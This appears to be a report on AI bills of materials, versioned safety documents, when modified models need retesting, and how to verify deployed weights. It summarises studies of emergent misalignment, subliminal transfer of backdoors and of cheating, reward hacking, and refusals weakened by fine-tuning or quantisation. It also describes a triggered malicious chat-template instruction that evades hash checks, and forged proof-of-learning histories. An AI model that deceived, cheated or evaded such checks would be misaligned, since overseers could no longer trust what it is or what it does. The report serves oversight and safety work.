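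SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system. Both can link a model to its parent model and its data, which makes them much better for tracing a fault than a model card.

SPDX's links are too general for some purposes, however. In version 3.0.1, Chat 1.1 and Mini 1 could both be "descendantOf" Chat 1, although Chat 1.1 started from Chat 1's weights and Mini 1 only learned from Chat 1's answers. A record's author could describe the distillation as an operation with its own inputs, but would have to explain in words what kind of operation it was. The links are also optional. SPDX's *AI* profile requires a model to have two links to licence information but doesn't require any to a parent or a dataset, so the company could file a valid record of Heron with no lineage in it.

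The working group kept the requirements light, choosing 36 of 103 possible fields, because practitioners had resisted earlier drafts that tried to capture everything, and most organisations didn't have the information. The group planned to add fine-tuning lineage in version 3.1. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that the test release has 76 types of link, up from 59.

The official example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a speech model. It names the model's parent, "base-phoneme-model" 0.9.0, and links to a document on how that parent was made, but it gives the version of the training data only as "SNAPSHOT". If Heron's engineers had recorded their data this way, nobody could have told whether Chat 1 used the faulty version of the conversations or a corrected one.

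The G7 group's minimum elements for AI bills of materials include lineage as part of a general description of the model, alongside its abilities and limitations. That description is easy for a person to read but would be hard for a program to use to trace a fault through hundreds of models. The elements are also voluntary.

The record that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 is the most useful for warnings. Each record would have a version number, and when someone flagged a model, the system would follow the lineage graph and notify the owners of everything built on that model. Companies could keep private records and combine them with the public ones. But Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't require closed companies to reveal training details, so the recorded lineage would often end at the first commercial model.

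Approvals are the entries most consistently missing, and they matter most for a release gate. Ojewale and colleagues add them in a log that also records waivers and signed-off statements, such as a confirmation that testing is complete. A company could also treat a deployment entry as valid only if an approval entry comes before it. If the deployment software enforced that rule, the record would become part of the gate.

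### Safety documents need versions too

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it on June 11 and June 25. Until the June 25 revision, the executive summary rated the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section gave the correct rating, "very low". Anyone who quoted the summary before then overstated Anthropic's estimate.

Other corrections concerned which model or test a result described. On June 11, Anthropic relabelled figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable", which matters because the two products have different safeguards. On June 25, it explained that it had described a grading change for BenchCAD, a design test, but had published scores from runs without that change.

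The June 11 revision also covered the change to Fable 5's safeguards on building frontier models, which now switched such requests to an Opus model. The old description had been accurate for the product on sale on June 9, and anyone studying an answer needs the description that applied when it was given. Anthropic kept some of the old description in the section on model welfare and marked it as old, but removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards because it was "no longer relevant", although it is still relevant to the first two days.

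Anthropic's dated list of changes is good practice, because few readers would have noticed the changes without it. A lineage record should likewise point to "the system card of June 11" rather than "the system card", and an approval should identify the version the reviewers read. Under the Code of Practice, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, companies must update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documents until ten years after the model goes on the market.

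### What companies disclose now

The Fable 5 card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. After pretraining, the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The section on training gives no parent checkpoint, dataset versions or dates for these steps. Anthropic is more precise about which version it tested. Unless the card specifies otherwise, the results come from the final snapshots of the two products.

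Publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal more about its history. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google had released its Gemma models without sharing the training details. Ojewale and colleagues give an example of fuller disclosure in OLMo, an open model whose developers documented the data, filters and training settings in detail.

European regulators can see more than the public. The EU's AI Office can request the completed form, including the description of the training process, but it must state a legal basis and keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build on a model are entitled to the list of dependencies but not the description of training. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing any of this information.

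In the card's account of its training data, Anthropic's only stated reason for secrecy is the word "proprietary". There is a good commercial argument for keeping the data mix and training settings secret, because they are expensive to work out and a rival could copy them. Companies probably also worry that a detailed list of sources would help people sue them over copyright.

A company can withhold the sensitive entries and still commit to their contents, so neither reason justifies hiding the whole graph. *Tribuo* (2021), a Java machine-learning library, stores each model's history inside the model and lets the owner replace confidential history with a hash that points to a private copy.

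A developer could also publish a few facts about each public version: its identifier, the date of its last training, its parent if that was also public, and which tests were run on that exact version. A rival would learn almost nothing from these facts about how to build the model. Publishing them could be embarrassing, though, because the makers of Heron Chat, for example, would have to admit that their most thorough test report covers a different checkpoint.

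## When a changed model must be tested again

Heron's makers could reasonably hope that Chat 1's test results still hold for Chat 1.1, since the patch was small. A company cannot repeat weeks of testing after every small change, so it needs a way to tell which changes matter. This became harder in 2025, when two discoveries showed that a little training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on quite different subjects.

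### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity.

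Most answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned, comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. Insecure code alone therefore cannot be the cause. Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but one explanation is that a malicious assistant would secretly give users insecure code, so training a model to do this strengthens malicious behaviour in general.

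Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried twelve open-weight models, training each on 5,400 examples. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in only one, although the two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

These results make retests harder to plan. A company can't rule out the effect by trying new data on a small, cheap model first, because the small model may not show it. Nor can it test the model from one training run and assume that a repeat of the run will be safe. Even two checkpoints from a single run can differ. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply, so tests at step 8 would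 have given no warning about the model at step 40.

Stopping training early is therefore a possible remedy. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could prevent it and keep at least 90% of the skill. This worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent this always left them with less than 90% of the skill.

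The results for honest training are more reassuring. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. For 12 of those datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no effect. Heron's refusal examples look more like the good answers. But the team also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, such as deceiving users or giving dangerous advice. A retest with only one overall score could miss this kind of change.

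A model also needs testing after it has been repaired. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and make the model resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come largely from a superficial feature of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three repairs that companies use in practice. These reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only when a prompt contained certain cues.

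Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers have induced emergent misalignment through reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. If the grader for checkpoint B's programming tasks accepted programs that faked their results, B may have learned to cheat and become misaligned outside programming as well. The engineer's check that the original fault was gone would not have detected this.

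### Subliminal learning

Later in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on numbers from a misaligned teacher also made some students misaligned.

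The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically that if the two start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, whatever the outputs are about.

In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues transferred traits more worrying than a fondness for owls from teacher models to students. One teacher had a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. It answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game. After training on its numbers, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared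 with 10.9% before. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. A company that distils its own model can use these probabilities, while an outsider often sees only the text.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the student had a different system prompt in testing than in training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when training all the weights of a very small model. Whether or not the effect requires LoRA, testers could miss the trait by using a system prompt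 under which it doesn't appear.

Transfer between unrelated models seems to be possible but weak. When Tang and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats led another copy of Qwen to name cats in 57% to 80% of answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model.

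### A risk that reading the data does not reveal

A careful engineer would normally check training data by reading it or running a classifier to find bad content. Neither check would find anything wrong with a list of numbers, and the same problem occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on paraphrases from a teacher model that favored dolphins raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points. It rose by 18 points even when the text contradicted that preference. The paper concludes that filtering for content is not enough, but that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may still work.

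Ancestry is therefore itself evidence about risk. Suppose Heron's makers have Chat 1 write clear, accurate explanations of programs and train Code 1 on them. Both models come from Base 1, so traits are more likely to transfer between them. If the company later finds that Chat 1 misleads users, it should test Code 1 for the same fault, even if every explanation was correct. Mini 1 also learned from Chat 1's answers, but it started as a different, untrained model, so it's less likely to pick up traits that the answers don't show. The lineage record would let the company decide to test Code 1 first.

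Better ways to inspect data may reduce this reliance on ancestry. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal transfer in all eight new training tasks tested, and presents a method for detecting and blocking it without harming task performance. The experiments used animal preferences, so companies don't yet know whether the method would catch a subtler trait that nobody thought to look for.

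### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Most changes to models are more ordinary than the ones in these experiments. A company might fine-tune a model on legal questions, or shrink it so that it runs on a laptop. Several teams have measured how such changes affect safety.

*SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on four everyday tasks. On average, the share of attacks that got harmful answers rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *NeST* (2026) found a rise from 44.5% to 53.8% across ten fine-tuned models. Both papers propose a repair, which gives the researchers a reason to look for cases where one is needed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, found that using a different benchmark or grader can reverse the conclusion of such tests, and that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with nonsense,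 which automated graders judge unreliably.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of a published model is of little use for judging its derivatives, because anyone can remove the refusal training for a few hundred dollars. Their argument holds for someone who wants an unsafe model. For developers with ordinary aims, an average rise of eight or nine points suggests that the published model's results are a useful but slightly optimistic guide, though a single derivative could be much worse than the average.

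Some of those bad cases come from compression. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar compared 45 quantised versions of six small models with their originals. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst was a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. A company that checked only answer quality would have approved all nine.

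Compressing a model can also increase refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Kaya compressed three small models by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, one model went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Another complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The third showed no significant change. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the cause was the particular pattern of rounding errors. Another common format of similar size did not change the behaviour of either affected model. Kaya concludes that each compressed build needs its own comparison with the original.

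Kaya also found that much gentler compression, which left the models almost identical, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. Some answers became worse and about as many improved, so the overall rate hardly changed. A retest must therefore compare rates over many prompts. If a harmful-answer rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a team with 200 prompts should expect four harmful answers before the change and eight after, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,100 prompts for each version.

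### Which evidence a company can keep

After updating a model, a company can often reuse the tasks, the scoring rules, the reference answers and its evidence about unchanged parts of the system, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026). But claims about what the model outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially.

Even among claims about outputs, some seem more likely than others to stay true after further training. If Chat 1 knew too little virology to help a weapon-maker, 6,000 examples about refusing requests are unlikely to have taught Chat 1.1 the subject. Kadadekar's results suggest that refusals are more fragile, since they collapsed in some models that kept their general abilities. A company short of time should therefore usually retest refusals and honesty first, and dangerous knowledge when the new training is related to it. This is only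 a rule of thumb, because an ability can also improve unexpectedly. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on unrelated answers raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

A model may need to be tested again even if its weights haven't changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, caching and routing between models as part of the tested configuration. It recommends that every reliability claim specify the version tested and the changes that would trigger a new assessment.

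*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card whose findings apply "only to this specific release" and checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to replace the card with new evaluations. This is a sensible default for people outside the developer who download a model and may know little about its history. A company that makes dozens of checkpoints a week would need a lighter level of testing for small changes.

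### What triggers a new assessment at companies

Early company policies used computation and time to measure how much a model had changed. Anthropic's October 2024 policy relied on "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed and was notably more capable in risky areas, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Checkpoint B's three days of training would have added almost nothing toward the thresholds in either policy.

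OpenAI's current rules depend more on judgement. OpenAI updates its report when something has undermined the case for accepting the risks, and it also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers no update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

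The first exemption would cover a model that had become less honest without becoming more capable, although another part of the rules might still apply to it. The second saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the old model for months after its replacement arrives.

Other companies' triggers can be vaguer. One of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined calls for a new risk assessment when "components are significantly modified", but it doesn't define how to measure significance. An engineer facing a launch date could therefore decide that a change is too small to require a new assessment.

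### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

The Code lets a company save work by comparing a new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. Broadly, the company can do this only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, finds no meaningfully higher scores on light capability tests, and knows of no other difference that would raise the risk.

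If a model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It also does not have to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The exemption suits a smaller, weaker sibling of a model that the company has tested thoroughly. It suits a fine-tuned version less well, because light capability tests would not detect emergent misalignment or a loss of refusals. The requirement that the company know of no other difference covers both problems, but a company that hasn't tested for them may not know about them. It could close most of this gap by adding a few thousand prompts on refusals and honesty to the light tests.

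### One third of the original training

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under EU rules, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

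For a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations, the line is at about 1.7×10²⁵. The fine-tuning in the experiments was nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein put GPT-4o at about 200 billion weights. If each of 5,400 examples is 500 tokens long, training on all of them once takes

6 × (2×10¹¹) × (5,400 × 500) ≈ 3×10¹⁸ operations,

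or about one five-millionth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. The original developer may keep its training computation secret, so the guidelines have fallback figures. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as one third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The first of these is still about a million times as much as the fine-tune.

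The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Its *General FAQ* states that this happens only "in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. This spares thousands of small firms from duties designed for frontier developers. The threshold only determines who is responsible, so a change that falls below it is not necessarily safe.

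The rule also does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life and "never a new model". OpenAI could double the training of one of its models without creating a new model under this rule. Its duty to reassess the model would instead come from the Code's rules on keeping risk assessments and reports up to date.

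### California's running total

Developers have to count the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, so they cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. If a company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ operations and later adds 3×10²⁵, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the law covers the model.

| Original training | Later training | EU: would an outside modifier pass the one-third line? | California: is the total above 10²⁶? |
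|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁵ | 3×10¹⁸ | No, the line is 1.7×10²⁵ | No |
| 5×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | Yes | No, the total is 7×10²⁵ |
| 8×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | Yes, the line is 2.7×10²⁵ | Yes, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ |
| 1.2×10²⁶ | 3×10¹⁸ | No, the line is 4×10²⁵ | Yes, before the change as well as after |

The running total shows only when a model first comes under the law. After that, as in the last row, the developer must publish a new report if it releases a "substantially modified" version. The law does not define this phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A company could therefore decide that a fine-tune as small as the one that corrupted GPT-4o was insubstantial, and the law sets no numerical threshold that would contradict it.

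### Compute, capability or type of change

Each way of deciding when to retest makes its own mistakes.

| Trigger | Changes it misses | Needless tests it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | Small fine-tunes, compression, new system prompts | Long training on harmless material |
| Measured capability | Worse behaviour from an equally capable model | Higher scores on skills that have little to do with danger |
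| Type of change | Changes that nobody listed or that someone mislabelled | Small fine-tunes that alter nothing important |

The amount of computation used in training is useful in law because it can be counted easily and with little room for dispute, but it is a poor guide to how much a fine-tune has changed a model's behaviour. Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but it can trigger a retest only if someone has already ordered the measurement. Neither criterion would have triggered a retest of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

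The type of change is the best trigger for initial tests, because the lineage record contains it as soon as an engineer starts the work. The company could run a short set of tests after any new training, merge or compression, and go on to the full set if a result changed or if the new data concerned a dangerous subject. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the EU Code, similarly has separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations. As a backstop, the company would also run the full set after training that used a very large amount of computation, whatever the short tests found.

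A regulator can also approve some changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes this approach in the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. The paper proposes a "recipe card" that records how often a training recipe produces a model that fails its tests. An auditor could then repeat a few training runs, and if many of the resulting models failed, that would be strong evidence that the card was wrong.

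Estimating how often a training recipe produces a failing model would help a company that retrains every week on fresh data of the same kind. But a low failure rate would not be enough to approve any particular checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein found three models that turned out well with one random seed and badly with another, so the company would still need to test each retrained model.

### Small steps and medical devices

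Another weakness of retesting only after a significant change is that small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a test. US regulators know this problem from medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get most moderate-risk devices cleared by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. That device may itself have been cleared because it was similar to an earlier one. Even if each step is small and reasonable, the last device in the chain can be very different from the first.

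DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip reached the US market in this way. Its metal ball and socket shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years, and DePuy recalled the hip in 2010. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. No clinical trial had tested the new combination of parts before it went on sale.

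The same could happen to a chatbot. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of attacks, and its developer treats an update as similar to the previous version if it adds no more than two percentage points. Ten updates could each pass and together raise the rate to 30%. If the developer compared every update with the original instead, the second could fail at 14%, four points above the original.

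The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem by telling manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version it last cleared, so that all the small changes since then are counted together. The EU Code similarly requires that a reference model has normally been through the full risk assessment itself, so a company can't use one exempted model to exempt the next. It can, however, use an older model that was on the market before the Code.

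Heron's makers could adopt the same rule by comparing every later version with Chat 1, the last one to pass the full set of tests. They would need the lineage record to know that Chat 1 was that version. They would also need to keep its weights, because if someone discovers a danger that the original tests did not cover, they would have to run new tests on Chat 1 to find out whether it had the problem too.

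## Checking that records match the weights

Heron's makers can look up Chat 1 in their own record and load the file it points to. An outsider can't be as sure of the match, because a company could provide a record of one model while its servers run another, by mistake or on purpose. The outsider needs to check whether the tested weights are the ones in use and whether they were made the way the record describes. If the company cooperates, existing tools work fairly well for the first check but much less well for the second.

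### From a checkpoint to a signed record

Heron's patched chat model, Chat 1.1, might consist of dozens of large weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The company starts by computing a hash of every file.

The company then digitally signs the hashes with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In this format, one signature covers a list of all the files and their hashes, so the check reveals whether anyone has replaced a file on the list.

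At this point an outsider can tell who vouched for Chat 1.1, but not how the company trained or tested it. To document this, the company adds attestations. The training attestation would record that fine-tuning the checkpoint with Chat 1's hash on a particular file of refusal examples produced the checkpoint whose hash begins b81d. The testing attestation would record that Report 5 describes tests of b81d. A reader can follow the training attestations back to Base 1 by checking that the output of each step is the input of the next. Ideally the testers sign their results with their own key, so that the company cannot edit them undetected.

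The OpenSSF format does not yet cover all of this. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add details such as the sources of training data. Sharif's broader draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers signed statements about training data, full and quantised weights, deployments and individual outputs.

### The check before a model goes live

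Signatures protect users only if servers check them before loading a model. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, July 2026) proposes a design in which software checks a signed release manifest before a model can serve users. The manifest contains a hash that covers the model, its prompt, its tools and the rules for routing requests. It also lists the measured risk and the maximum allowed risk in six areas, including cyberattack and chemical or biological harm. A security approver and a safety approver sign it independently.

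| Check | What keeps the model offline |
|---|---|
| Signatures | A signature is missing or invalid |
| Match | The model or its configuration differs from the manifest |
| Expiry | The approval has run out |
| Findings | A problem that blocks release is still open |
| Readiness | Access limits, monitoring, rollback, security review or approval is missing |
| Risk | The measured risk in any area is above its limit |

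Every condition must hold, so an excellent score in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. Checkpoint B would have failed the hash check because the approved file's hash begins with 7c1e and B's begins with e904. Any material change to a live model also cancels its approval until the company has tested the new version and the approvers have signed again.

Chat 1.1 would also have stayed offline, because the company had postponed its tests for dangerous capabilities and had no risk figures to enter. Customers would have kept using Chat 1, which explained how to disable alarms. SAGE allows staff to restrict a live model or return to an earlier approved one in the meantime, but a company with a gate this strict would still want a fast set of tests for safety fixes.

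SAGE is a specification, and Eslamimehr did not deploy the release system. A check using a small mathematical model confirmed that the rules are consistent, for example that an AI model cannot go live with a condition unmet. The paper's experiments measured how chatbots respond to harmful requests, so they provide no evidence about how the gate would work at a company.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

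Eslamimehr acknowledges that matching hashes do "not validate manifest truth". If Iyer, who ran the Heron patch, trained on 7,000 examples but recorded 6,000, the signature on the false statement would be valid. Signing still helps, because Iyer could not easily deny having made the statement.

A hash also covers only what someone chose to include. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models by changing parts of the system that were not in the manifest. The hash check still passed when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, though this changed a third of the outputs. It also passed when they added an instruction to the chat template (the fixed text that surrounds each user's message), though this changed 78% of the outputs.

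They then hid a malicious instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger appeared. The hash check passed again, and the system made the same decisions as the clean version on the ordinary tests. It gave harmful answers to 50 of 58 prompts that contained the trigger.

A company should therefore include the system prompt, the template, the classifiers and their settings in the check, but harmless edits will then fail it too. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt or installed a minor software update, the hashes no longer matched, although every decision stayed the same. A quantised copy also fails, even if it behaves almost exactly like the original. Someone still has to find out what caused each mismatch, because compression can weaken refusals, as Kadadekar found.

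Testing outputs cannot replace hashing. The strongest grader in the study, GPT-5-nano, accepted 94.1% of the answers from altered systems, compared with 88.6% for a set of simple rules. Most of those answers were correct, and a better grader recognises more correct answers. Su and colleagues also prove that if an alteration affects a fraction *ε* of answers, *N* random tests can raise the chance of an alarm by at most *N* × *ε* above the false-alarm rate. For example, 1,000 tests add at most one percentage point for an instruction that one prompt in 100,000 triggers.

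### Audrey Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, August 2026) that even if a lab publishes a safety case, invites auditors and issues a system card, outsiders currently can't verify that the public is using the system the auditors examined or that the record of the tests is complete. Major operating systems now normally have reproducible builds, in which each component has a hash, whereas the name "Model 4.5" might refer to a different model tomorrow.

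OpenAI returns a short code with its answers that is meant to identify the configuration behind them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of this code, made over two months for six model names. No model name had a code stable enough to identify a single system, including the dated names that are supposed to stay fixed. The code can change when OpenAI updates its serving software, so the result doesn't show that the weights changed, but a customer can't use the code to rule that out.

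Tang proposes three steps:

1. The lab makes a hash part of each deployed model's name and runs the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the system card's tests inside secure hardware and keeps a permanent record of them, with complete transcripts.
3. It deposits an exact copy of the deployed system and commits to a schedule for making it public, for example once public models already exceed it on every tracked risk.

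Nobody can verify the hash in a model's name without comparing it with the file, so the first step depends on the other two. Once the file is public, anyone can hash it, rerun the recorded prompts and see whether the answers match. This check might come years after a lab has misled people, but a lab that knows the file will become public has a strong reason not to lie. The third step would be the hardest to get companies to accept. They would be giving away a product they might still be selling, and a risk that nobody tracked could turn up after release.

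Until then, Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a lab prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights.

### Tests inside secure hardware

The secure hardware in Tang's second step is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature and the hashes before sending any data.

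*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link an audit to the model that people later use. The developer loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the data. When the model goes into service, a second enclave hashes the weights it receives and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Users can get a signed statement with each answer. This method comes close to directly checking whether the approved model is the one running.

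The design also covers compressed copies. An enclave can compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. This establishes where the copy came from, but not that it is as safe as the original.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same kind of processor cost $2.61 without an enclave, and a graphics chip (GPU) cost $0.12. According to Schnabl and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs are orders of magnitude slower still.

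Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the protection slowed a large model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Poorly configured software reduced speed by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

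Google DeepMind tried the approach with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Evaluators from AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran prompts on the model. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Anthropic and UK AISI had tested the method in 2024, but only with public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

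The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that they could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The model fitted on a single GPU, while the largest models would need many machines working together. The biggest practical obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

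The pilot was meant to protect both sides' secrets. Even a flawless version would only establish which model was in the enclave during the test. To show that customers get the same model, Google would have to serve them from enclaves too, or let someone compare the hashes. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would make it possible to trace outputs to a specific set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI. The page also cautions that using enclaves means trusting the company that designs and makes the chip. Researchers have broken the protection of several such chips.

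### Proofs of training

An enclave could in principle attest to training too, by signing the hashes of the data that went in and the weights that came out. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. A frontier run uses many thousands of GPUs, and their study did not cover connections between machines.

Another approach is to repeat part of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had the developer save regular checkpoints and record which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

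Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed that someone who had only the finished weights could fake a training history that passed the check, using less computation than honest training. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* described further attacks and concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

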